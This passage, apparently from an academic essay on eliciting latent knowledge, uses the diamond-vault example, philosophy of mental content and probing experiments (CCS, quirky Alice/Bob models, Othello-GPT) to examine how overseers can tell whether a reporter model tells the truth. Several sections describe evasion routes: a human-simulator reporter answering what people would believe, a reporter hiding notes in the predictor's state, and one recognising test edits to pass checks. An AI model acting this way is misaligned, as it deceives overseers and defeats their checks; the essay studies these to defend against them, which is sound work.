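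Lewis understood charity differently. He thought an interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs that would be reasonable given Karl's evidence and history, even if the interpreter doesn't share them. Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an example of a latent variable, illustrates the difference. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A listener who thought there was no such planet, and wanted above all to agree with the astronomers, might decide that by "planet" they meant a point in a calculation. Lewis's interpreter would consider their evidence, take them to mean a planet, and then ask whether they were right.

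In the vault case, Lewis's version gives the result the owner needs. The predictor has inferred that somebody took the diamond, so "No" is a reasonable answer to a question about the diamond, and we can take it at face value. Given that inference, the human simulator's "Yes" would be unreasonable as a belief about the diamond, so it makes better sense as a statement of what people would believe.

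But the owner has to know what is reasonable to believe in the predictor's position. The owner and the predictor have the same video and plan, and the owner thinks the reasonable conclusion is that the diamond is safe. To see why that is wrong, the owner would need to know what the predictor has inferred, which is what the reporter was supposed to reveal.

An unreasonable system would also be hard to interpret. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes. When they accurately report that a player was onside, he rules the player offside. His call is honest but false, and an interpreter who didn't know about his suspicions might wonder whether he meant something else by "offside".

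### Truth comes cheap

An interpreter has to choose between many possible readings. We can treat the labels as a set of sentences, such as "In episode 12, the diamond is on the pedestal", and the predictor's states as the things the words in those sentences could stand for. Training a translator then amounts to searching for a dictionary, from words to states, that makes all the sentences true. But "true" here means only true under that dictionary, and very different dictionaries can make all the sentences true.

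Developers could therefore have a guarantee that their reporter translates, meaning that it always uses its dictionary and never alters the result, and still have the wrong dictionary. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either one can object to a bad translation, but nothing in this training process can object on the predictor's side.

Suppose the predictor has five yes-or-no states, which can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns. A reporter that answers one question assigns "Yes" or "No" to each pattern. If the training cases cover 20 patterns, the labels don't settle the answers for the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different reporters fit every label. Each new pattern the developers label halves this number, and reporters that fit by accident tend to fail as labels accumulate. But the developers can't label any patterns that occur only when there is an undetectable fake.

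Hilary Putnam argued, more radically, that even if we knew every true sentence, their truth wouldn't determine what their words refer to. A vault might contain only a diamond on a pedestal, a glowing lamp and a ticking clock. We could then shuffle what the words stand for.

| Expression | Usual reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the lamp |
| "the lamp" | the lamp | the clock |
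| "the clock" | the clock | the diamond |
| "is on the pedestal" | applies to the diamond | applies to the lamp |
| "glows" | applies to the lamp | applies to the clock |
| "ticks" | applies to the clock | applies to the diamond |

On the shuffled reading, "The diamond is on the pedestal" concerns the lamp and is still true, because "is on the pedestal" now applies to the lamp. "The clock glows" is false on both readings. This works for any shuffle. Let I(a) be the thing that a name stands for, I(F) the set of things that a predicate applies to, and π a rule that swaps each thing for another without using any thing twice. Then

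I(a) is in I(F) exactly when π(I(a)) is in π(I(F))

Putnam extended the argument to every possible situation. If a thief takes the diamond, the shuffled "is on the pedestal" no longer applies to the lamp, so the sentence becomes false on both the ordinary and the shuffled reading.

Someone might reply that "diamond" refers to diamonds because they cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can shuffle what "cause" stands for too. Lewis objected that a limit on reference doesn't depend on people accepting a sentence that states it. On his view, an interpretation is better if it assigns words more natural properties, which also bear on Goodman's puzzle about grue. The usual reading is better because diamonds share a structure of carbon atoms, while the shuffled "is on the pedestal" stands for a very unnatural property, which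 a lamp has only when a diamond is somewhere else in the room.

Putnam's shuffle wouldn't harm the owner of the vault. The sentence about the diamond is true in the same situations on either reading, including those with fakes, so the owner would get the same information. The harmful dictionaries are those that match the intended one on the labelled cases but differ from it elsewhere.

Lewis's preference for natural properties helps to explain what "Yes" means in those cases, since "diamond" is more natural than "diamond or anything people would take for one". But it supports giving both reporters' answers the same meaning, and developers can't use it to predict which dictionary training will produce.

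If the predictor already models people, training may produce a second-hand simulator, which answers by reading the predictor's model of what the teacher would conclude, as in the lightning example. Such a reporter applies a single dictionary consistently. Developers could penalize reporters that rely heavily on a small part of the predictor, but the model of people might be spread over a large part of it. A reporter could also avoid the penalty by processing many other states in ways that don't affect its answers.

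A reporter could also translate badly by making up a new dictionary for each answer. It would work out what the teacher would say, then look for a dictionary that makes that answer true. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians have methods for constructing one. To build such a dictionary, the reporter would only need a predictor with enough states.

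For example, if the teacher would say "Yes" about episode 1, the reporter picks a state that is on and treats it as the one that represents the diamond. In episode 2 the teacher would say "Yes" again but that state is off, so the reporter picks another. Each answer is true according to the dictionary used for that episode. Since a plain human simulator gives the same answers with less work, training would probably produce this reporter only if developers rewarded it for supplying a dictionary. They could instead require one dictionary for all episodes, but a second-hand simulator would meet that requirement.

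Developers therefore need evidence about how the predictor works, in addition to the truth of the teacher's sentences. They might train the reporter on the judgements of experts who have traced what parts of the predictor do, starting with small ones. The experts could also follow each state from when it first appeared in training. The reporter would learn any systematic mistakes the experts made, but its training would depend on how the predictor works.

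### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a research programme for working out what AI systems believe and want from how they work. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, because each combines an attitude with a proposition. Someone can believe that it will rain, hope that it will, or think it 25% likely. Chalmers argues that identifying a system's attitudes requires more than finding which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system represents an outcome as a goal or as something that has already happened.

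The programme's central aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, recording a system's most important attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might show that it has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to a certain square will win, and so adopts the goal of making that move. A log for the vault might show a judgement that the diamond is gone, another that people will think it is there, and a goal of giving the answer people would accept. An owner who could read that log would know the reporter was a human simulator.

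Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl from complete physical knowledge was not a practical task. Chalmers thinks the AI version is more practical, because researchers can know nearly everything about a network's structure, weights and activity. They would need a theory of content to get from these facts to attitudes. According to Chalmers, the two main ideas in existing theories are that a state's content depends on the information it carries and that it depends on how the system uses the state. He says philosophers increasingly combine them, because information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, while use often leaves content indeterminate.

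In the easy vault cases, the predictor's state for the diamond carries the same information as its state for what people will believe, which was the difficulty for Dretske. The states differ more in how the predictor uses them. It uses the diamond state to forecast what happens if the fake falls apart, and the belief state to forecast what the owner will say. Someone who traced those uses could tell the states apart without labels for any fakes, but only if the predictor makes both kinds of forecast.

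Chalmers doesn't claim that anyone has a complete theory of content or a reliable thought logger. Researchers have to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activity, on cases where they already know the facts, and in realistic settings they often don't. He says that training a system to report its own internal states accurately would raise the thought-logging problem again. He also warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade logging.

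### Whether language models believe anything

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They divide the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence for representation, but the evidence about action, which interpretationists care about most, is inconclusive.

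One doubt is that a model which only produces text can't really act. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. One version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer after playing the other role, which suggests planning that takes the other player into account, but another version's offers didn't change.

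They take instability to be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to say that the model has a single set of beliefs and goals. Perhaps each conversation involves a separate agent, one that wants to win at chess and another that wants to write a poem. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied answers. In that case, changeable answers might be a sign that the model is lying rather than that it has no beliefs. Chalmers suggests a third description, that the model is between believing and not believing, as people sometimes are.

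If Goldstein and Levinstein are right about the goal of pleasing the user, a model's answers may be better evidence about the user than about what the model believes. Such a model would be close to a human simulator, except that it would adapt to a particular person instead of predicting what a careful viewer would conclude. Developers could test for this without knowing where the diamond is. They could ask about the same episode several times, changing only what the questioner claims to think, and see whether the answer follows the claim. A reporter that changed its answer would not be a direct translator, but one that didn't might still be simulating a careful viewer whose opinion doesn't depend on who is asking.

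Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of belief to be easier for philosophers who require the right internal representations than for interpretationists, because researchers have limited behavioural evidence about language models but complete access to their internal states. In the version published in 2026, they add that there may be no definite answer, because language models may differ too much from the minds for which people developed the concept of belief. An interpretationist could easily accept this, since two interpretations can be equally good. The owner of the vault would still want to know which plans the reporter will approve, and both interpretations would have to predict the same approvals.

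## Structural resemblance as a test of the mechanism

Two interpretations of a reporter can both fit every answer it has given so far but predict different answers to the next question. To find out which is right, developers have to look at how the reporter arrives at its answers, and they can use theories based on structural resemblance to decide what to look for. On these theories, a system's states represent part of the world because relations among the states mirror relations among the things in it, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Changing a map changes where a traveller who relies on it ends up. Developers could likewise change the predictor's internal model of the vault and check whether the reporter's answers change to match.

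### Four places and four states

A structural resemblance is a mapping that preserves relations. Let R be a relation among internal states, S a relation among things in the world, and f a mapping that pairs each state with a different thing. Then f preserves the relation if, for every two states a and b,

R(a, b) exactly when S( f(a), f(b) )

Suppose a thief has to pass through four places in a row: the door, the corridor, the cage and the pedestal. The predictor has four states, k, l, m and n. The only strong connections are between k and m, m and l, and l and n. Let R be "strongly connected to" and S be "next to". If we pair k with the door, m with the corridor, l with the cage and n with the pedestal, two states are strongly connected exactly when their places are next to each other.

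There are 24 ways to pair four states with four places. Only one other pairing preserves the relation, and it reverses the row, pairing k with the pedestal and n with the door. The resemblance therefore rules out 22 pairings but doesn't determine which end is the door. We need a further fact to settle that, such as which state becomes active when the door opens.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the usual example from biology, the map in a rat's brain. Each of the rat's "place cells" is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected and tend to fire together, so the connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. The cells don't have to sit next to each other in the brain, because only the pattern of relations has to match.

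Patterns are easy to match if we may choose the relations as we like. M. H. A. Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who held that we can know at most the structure of the physical world. In the version that Bueno and Meier discuss, anyone with enough objects can make any structure fit them. To see how, take any of the 24 pairings, however silly, and define a new relation among the states:

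R*(a, b) exactly when S( f(a), f(b) )

The pairing now preserves R* by definition. If it matches k to the door and n to the corridor, R* holds between k and n, even though no connection in the predictor links them. All 24 pairings pass in this way, so the claim that *some* relation among the states mirrors the vault means only that the predictor has at least four states.

Votsis's *Is Structure Not Enough?* denies that Newman's objection makes knowledge of structure uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) distinguishes two readings of the objection. On one, to know the structure of the world is only to know how many things there are. On the other, we know how things are related but not which things they are, which is far from trivial. Both readings fit the vault example. If we invent the relation after we look, we learn only how many things there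 are, but if we settle on "strongly connected to" beforehand, we learn the layout of the vault, except for which end is which.

A large network contains many relations, such as connection strengths and distances between patterns of activity, and some of them will match something outside it by chance. A relation chosen in advance could be one of these.

### A map has to guide something

The standard repair is to let a resemblance help determine content only if the system exploits it, as Shea (2014) argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*. In one of his examples, which Williams repeats, the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and their order from light to dark happens to match the order of some things nearby. Nothing in the brain responds to hue, so the hues don't represent anything.

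Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain use in terms of cause and effect. The match between an internal structure and its target helps to cause a system's success if changing how closely they match would systematically change how well the system does its job. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine distorting the pattern of activity among the place cells of a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat relies on this map, it should find the food less often as the distortion increases.

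The map by itself influences where the rat goes, but the rat's success depends on how well the map fits the maze. If we also rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would take a different route and still find the food. So the structure of the brain alone doesn't explain the rat's success, even though this experiment changes only the brain. The fit between map and maze needn't be perfect, since a map with too much detail takes too long to use.

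A thermostat contains a resemblance that it doesn't use. Its metal strip bends as the room gets warmer, so the order of the strip's shapes mirrors the order of temperatures. Suppose we alter the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 degrees than to its shape at 34. The thermostat still works, as long as the new shape occurs only at 33 degrees and sets the furnace correctly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call such a part a detector. According to Artiga (2026), structuralists hold that representational mechanisms differ significantly from detectors, largely because representational mechanisms exploit a resemblance.

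Maps can also guide plans that nobody has carried out. A rat's place cells sometimes fire in sequence while the rat is asleep or choosing a route. The example suits the vault, where the predictor assesses plans in advance. But in a reply to critics, Shea accepts that we need more detail about place cells before we can conclude that they amount to a map.

### A match with the world or with text

Williams asks whether language models that handle only text use any resemblance to the world. In one study he reviews, from 2021, Abdou and colleagues gave BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA prompts containing colour words. Similar colours tended to produce similar patterns of activity, so the arrangement of the patterns had a modest but statistically significant match with a standard three-dimensional chart of colours. In another, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read landmarks' positions and events' dates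 from the activity of Llama 2 and Pythia. Along certain directions, the activity for an event fell between the activity for earlier events and for later ones.

Both findings have a rival explanation. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so statistics about colour words mirror the colours. A model that matches those statistics will also match the colours, even if only the match with the words affects what the model does.

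Reading a property off a network's activity can't rule this out. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four claims that people run together when they call a state a representation: that it carries information, that the information is useful, that its format is usable, and that the system uses it. The signals leaving the eye, for example, carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information. Baker and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that information is available in some format but doesn't show that the system uses it.

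Williams's example of capital cities suggests how to separate the two explanations. France's capital, Paris, is also the city most often paired with the country's name. For Australia and Nigeria, writers probably mention Sydney and Lagos more often than the capitals, Canberra and Abuja. France corresponds to an easy case in the vault, and Australia to a convincing fake. Williams proposes adjusting a model's states to fit the real capitals more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics, and comparing how much each adjustment improves the model's performance.

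This experiment requires a standard for good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams, following Shea, bases the standard on the model's training history. If the model was trained only to predict text, it succeeds when it gives probable words. If people's ratings also shaped it, success can mean giving true answers, though the earlier doubt about whether ratings reward truth or approval applies here too. Even a model trained only to predict text might rely on the real capitals. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the facts and then add mistakes.

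Two experiments partly test for structural resemblance. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector to their internal state. The researchers took the vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to a state that would have produced "China", which pushed the answer towards "Beijing". The change had no effect in 37% of cases. Later steps in these models seem to respond to a relation between states, but this could be a relation between cities and countries or between their names.

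Chen and colleagues (2023) used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They pushed the activity for a city towards its true position or away from it. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only a little. Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how accurate, because these models were trained only to predict text. He also objects that they didn't try the rival adjustment towards the statistics of words. He concludes that a text-only model could represent the world, but that it will take more experiments of this kind to show which models do.

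### Changing the board

Board games gave researchers an early way to run such interventions, because the rules determine exactly what a network should do after each change. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT in 2022 and flipped discs in its internal representation of the board. Its predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could produce that board. This is hard to explain if the network was only matching sequences of moves it had seen.

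The first probes for these boards had to be fairly complicated. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that simple ones worked well if they classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, instead of as black or white. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful categories for it. This is a small case of ontology identification, because researchers had first looked for the right fact in the wrong categories.

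Later work found that a network can use parts of a map without having a coherent whole. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes in New York. The networks nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, and detours made them fail much more often. So an edit that works on one square or street may not work on others.

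Othello also lacks the vault's difficulty, because a person who knows the rules can always work out from the list of moves where the discs are. A reporter that translated Othello-GPT's internal state would therefore always give the same answers as one that simulated a careful person.

### Two changes and four reporters

In the vault example, developers could make the same kind of change inside the predictor and observe the reporter's answer. Let d be 1 if the predictor's diamond state represents the diamond as on the pedestal, and 0 if it represents the diamond as gone. Let v be 1 if a person who saw the predicted video and the plan would conclude the diamond is there, and 0 otherwise. The reporter's answer is R(d, v), with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

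Easy cases test only R(1, 1) and R(0, 0), and every reporter that fits the labels gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the answer depends only on d and v, this leaves exactly four possible reporters. To learn R(0, 1) and R(1, 0), developers start from an episode with the diamond in plain view. They change the diamond state d to "gone" and hold the predicted video v fixed. Then they restore the diamond state and change the video to one that shows a theft.

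| Reporter | Diamond state changed to "gone", video kept | Video changed to show a theft, diamond state kept |
|---|---|---|
| direct translator | No | Yes |
| human simulator | Yes | No |
| answers "Yes" if either d or v is 1 | Yes | Yes |
| answers "Yes" only if both are 1 | No | No |

Developers need both changes. If they changed only the diamond state, they couldn't tell the direct translator from the reporter in the last row. If they changed only the video, they couldn't tell the direct translator from the reporter in the third row, which resembles the one that approves the competent thief's plan. The Alignment Research Center's pair of worlds with identical pictures corresponds to changing only the diamond state. An owner might be content with the reporter in the last row, since its only mistakes are false alarms.

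In this test, the developers know what a direct translator should answer because they made the change themselves. A test with an actual fake would need a label from a person, who might be fooled.

This test would distinguish the three toy reporters that trained with identical error curves. In each, w₁ was the weight on the predictor's conclusion about the diamond (x₁), and w₂ was the weight on its expectation of what people would believe (x₂). Changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the reporter's answer by w₁, and the same change to x₂ lowers it by w₂. Developers would therefore measure drops of 1 and 0 for the direct translator, 0 and 1 for the human simulator, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the mixture.

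That human simulator was second-hand, meaning that it reads the predictor's state for people's beliefs rather than the video. If developers changed only the video, it would still answer "Yes", as the direct translator does. To expose it by changing what people would see and believe, they would have to change the belief state along with the video, though changing the diamond state would already have made them suspicious.

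A reporter could also answer a single yes-or-no question correctly by detecting the state of one switch in the predictor, without using the rest of the predictor's map. Questions about relations are harder to answer this way. With four places in a row, there are 16 ways to place the diamond and the thief. Developers could edit the predictor to represent each arrangement and ask whether the thief has reached the diamond, which of them is nearer the door, and whether the thief still has to pass the cage to get out. A reporter that relies on the predictor's map should answer all of these correctly without further training.

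### Finding the diamond state

The test assumes that the developers know which state is the diamond state. They would normally look for it with a probe trained on easy cases, where d and v are equal. A probe that reads

c · d + (1 − c) · v

gives the right value in every such case, whatever the number c is. So the probe has the same ambiguity as the reporter. If c is 0, the developers have found the state for appearances. When they change it in the belief that it is the diamond state, a human simulator will answer "No", and they will certify it as a direct translator.

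Structural resemblance partly solves the problem, because a state's relations to other states can identify it. Suppose the thief's picture in front of the camera tears at frame 80. Changing the state that represents the real diamond to "gone" should make the predictor forecast an empty pedestal from that frame on, while changing the state that represents people's beliefs should not. The method fails for thefts that could never affect the video.

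It also fails if the predictor has no fixed place for such facts. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, the predictor keeps a list of claims in its own language, and where it stores a claim depends on the order in which it detects things. The claim about the diamond might be on line 12 in one episode and line 900 in the next. Developers would have to find it again in each episode, and so would a reporter that reads the list properly.

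Even when developers have found the state, they may not be able to change it without changing anything else. Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as generating the video from its representation of what is happening. If developers set the diamond to "gone" and rerun the later steps, the video will show an empty pedestal, so v changes along with d. If they keep the old video instead, they combine a missing diamond, a working camera and a diamond on the screen, which the predictor's rules exclude. A contradictory state may have no right translation, so they could learn little from a strange answer.

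Developers could avoid the contradiction by also changing the camera state to "tampered with", which would explain the unchanged video. But they would then have to find that state too, and some reporters might answer "No" because of the tampering rather than the diamond. Developers would need a third case, in which somebody tampers with the camera but leaves the diamond in place. Othello-GPT predicts well for impossible boards, which gives some hope that networks can handle odd combinations, though a flipped disc is much less odd than a contradictory vault.

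### A reporter that keeps notes

Abram Demski won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes for a proposal that uses the reporter itself to find the states. Behind it is an idea called counterfactual correspondence, on which a translation is correct if changes to the predictor have the same consequences as the matching changes in the human's picture of the world. Let T translate a predictor's state z into human terms. Let g be a change to the predictor and g′ the matching change to the human's picture, and let P and H work out what follows in each. The requirement is

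T( P( g(z) ) ) = H( g′( T(z) ) )

The structural resemblance must preserve relations of cause and effect. We should get the same description whether we change the predictor, let it run and then translate the result, or translate first and then make the equivalent change in human terms.

In the proposal, a person first questions the reporter about an episode and then picks an answer to change, such as whether the diamond is still there. The training procedure searches for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer. It then reruns whatever the predictor computes from that state and asks the reporter more questions, and the person judges whether the answers are coherent. A reporter that relies only on the video is at a disadvantage, because the person can ask for a theft that leaves the video unchanged. The person then knows the diamond is gone,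 but an ordinary human simulator still answers, based on the video, that it is safe.

Demski also found a way for the reporter to cheat. The reporter treats one part of the predictor's state as a place for notes. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has watched the video. If something has altered it, the reporter reads the alteration as a message, such as "suppose the diamond has gone", and simulates a person who has watched the video and been told to suppose this. Its answers are consistent with one another, yet it never uses the predictor's representation of the vault. The search for the smallest change favours this reporter, because depicting a theft properly might mean changing 5,000 values in the predictor, while writing the note might mean changing only 20.

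Such a reporter would look suspicious because it reads the same place for every question. Developers could penalize that, but the reporter could spread its notes over many places. Developers could also add a little random noise after each change to blur the notes, but a note repeated enough times would survive, and the noise might do more harm to a direct translator, whose answers depend on the details of the state. Finally, they could have one reporter make the change and another answer the questions, which works only if the two haven't learned the same code.

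The equation has weaknesses even without cheating. If people are mistaken about what causes what, an accurate translation of the predictor won't match their expectations. Developers could reduce this problem by comparing the answers with several causal accounts, weighted by how plausible people find each one. A predictor may also reason backwards. If it infers an earlier theft from a later alarm, changing its state for the alarm will change its state for the theft, although the alarm didn't cause the theft. The predictor's internal steps then no longer follow the order of events in the vault.

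In the two-way test, developers choose the changes, so the reporter can't leave itself a note. It could still learn to recognise the developers' edits if they used the test during training. An edited state might have a mark that no ordinary episode produces, and a reporter could simulate people everywhere except where it finds that mark. Developers therefore have more reason to trust the result if they keep the test out of training and run it only on the finished reporter. Even then, if they discard every reporter that fails and train new ones until one passes, they select for any way of passing the test.

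### After training, not before

This test can provide evidence that the other theories needed but did not supply. Fodor's asymmetric dependence required developers to know which link they were breaking, and the predictor's forecasts can give them some evidence about that. The three toy reporters had the same training history, which is what a selection theory uses to assign content, but they answer differently after the two changes. Lewis's interpreter could use those answers to decide whether a reporter is honest but fooled or merely obliging, because only an obliging reporter keeps saying "Yes" after the diamond is gone from the predictor's picture.

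The test relies mostly on interventions rather than on resemblance, and a developer could run them without knowing the theory of structural representation. The theory adds a reason to test patterns of relations and a way to identify a state by its place in the pattern. It doesn't settle what a human simulator's "Yes" means, because in the easy cases a match with the diamond and a match with people's beliefs explain the simulator's success equally well. Williams's appeal to training history leads back to the dispute over what training selects for.

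The test also doesn't predict which reporter training will produce. For the toy reporters, it would recover the final weights, but those depended on random starting weights that training on the labels never corrected. Developers could run the test at intervals during training and stop early if a reporter began to follow the video. To predict this in advance, they would need to know how easily training can reach each of the predictor's states, and a state's resemblance to the vault doesn't determine that.

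## Experiments on reading out what a model knows

Since 2022, researchers have trained reporters on real language models. On most test questions, a person's belief, the model's conclusion and the truth all agree, so a high score doesn't show which of the three a reporter tracks. The useful experiments include questions on which at least two of them differ.

### Probes without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without using any labels, so that a probe couldn't copy the labellers' mistakes. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The model processes both, and from its activations the probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for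 "No". Training minimises

L = ( p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) )² + min( p⁺, p⁻ )²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Before training, the researchers average the activations of all texts with the same ending and subtract that average from each text's activations, so that the probe doesn't just detect the word "Yes".

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The questions were about matters such as the tone of film reviews and the topics of news stories. People can easily check the answers, so the scores don't support any one of the three readings over the others.

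The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave higher accuracy on the test questions.

One experiment by Burns and colleagues tries to separate what a model outputs from what it knows. They put several wrongly answered questions before each test question, hoping that the model would continue with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe detects something the model has computed, even when the output doesn't reflect it. The evidence is weak, though, because correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result also didn't hold when they attached the probe to the decoder,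 the part of the network that writes the answer. There, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Other features that pass for truth

CCS assumes that few features of a model besides truth are consistent in the way that L rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent in this way. To see why, suppose that a convincing fake is on the pedestal in the vault, and that one text says the diamond is there and the other says it isn't.

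| What the probe reads | p⁺ (it is there) | p⁻ (it isn't) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the predictor has concluded | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| what a person would believe | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing, so it always answers 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| nothing, so it always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A person's beliefs about the diamond are as consistent as the predictor's, so a probe for either has zero loss. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find one. Which probe training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

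Farquhar and colleagues then showed that this happens in practice. They took film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to sort the prompts perfectly by the added word.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction, a character called Alice who gives her opinion of each review. The prompt describes her as an expert whom everyone copies, but her opinions are random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion well and the tone of the review badly. This could be a human simulator in a real network, but the researchers point out that the probe may only detect whether the same word occurs twice, because the prompt contains both Alice's verdict and the verdict under test.

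A further experiment avoids that problem, because Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. In the examples before it, she sorts texts by topic and always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, and the rest gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, like the three toy reporters. Simpler methods that only look for the largest differences or clusters in the activations got most company questions right. So a reporter can come to follow a character's belief, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually will.

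Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency requirements would help, because a language model probably also represents other people's beliefs, and many of those are consistent too. The probes were also sensitive to wording that shouldn't affect a probe that had found the model's knowledge. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate with Chinchilla when the prompt asked for literal answers.

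### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

If consistency isn't enough, developers can train a probe on labels for easy questions and test whether it generalizes correctly. To study this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes when the name is Bob.

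Bob's mistakes follow rules. When he adds numbers, he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks 23 + 45 is 78. In geography, he says a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south.

The researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The right answer and the answer the model is about to give can differ when the prompt has Bob in it, but they are always the same in the training cases, so the training labels fit a probe for either one.

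To measure the outcome, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that a probe scores a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared each probe with a floor, set by a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the hard questions with Bob, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap.

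These results support the view that a probe tracks what the model has worked out, because the probe was mostly right when the output was wrong. They don't show that the probe tracks the fact independently of the model. Showing that would require questions on which the model itself is mistaken, and a probe that accurately read out such a mistake would be marked wrong.

Probes on middle layers usually kept giving the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on easy questions with Alice. Developers could apply this rule without labels for any hard case. But Mallen and colleagues preferred early layers because they had seen which probes did well with Bob, and the vault's developers couldn't check that.

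CCS did worse here than probes trained with labels, recovering 54% of the gap. It recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, even though being able to train on questions that nobody can label should have been an advantage. When they varied the wording of the prompts for one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share CCS recovered fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while the share recovered by the best method trained with labels fell from 87% to 83%.

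They also tried to detect unusual cases without working out the right answer. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions and flagged any case that didn't fit the pattern. On the same measure, this method scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. An owner could use such an alarm to reject a plan, as the Alignment Research Center hopes to do when a plan's video looks good for an unfamiliar reason.

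### How far the quirky models resemble the vault

Alice's easy questions correspond to the vault's easy cases, and Bob's hard questions to a convincing fake. In both, the labels fit two reporters that disagree on the hard cases. The probes that followed the model's output failed as ELK predicts, doing perfectly well until the two answers differed.

But the experimenters planted the error and knew every right answer. The error was also an easy case, because Bob's rules are simple and his name in the prompt indicates which rule to use, a cue that an undetectable fake does not provide.

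A linear probe is also too small to work out what a person would believe. It can only read an answer that the network has already computed, so it could act as a human simulator only if the network had already computed what a person would believe. One direction in the activations was enough to find the right answers, so no long dictionary was needed. The counterexamples to the regularizers depend on predictors for which translation is much harder.

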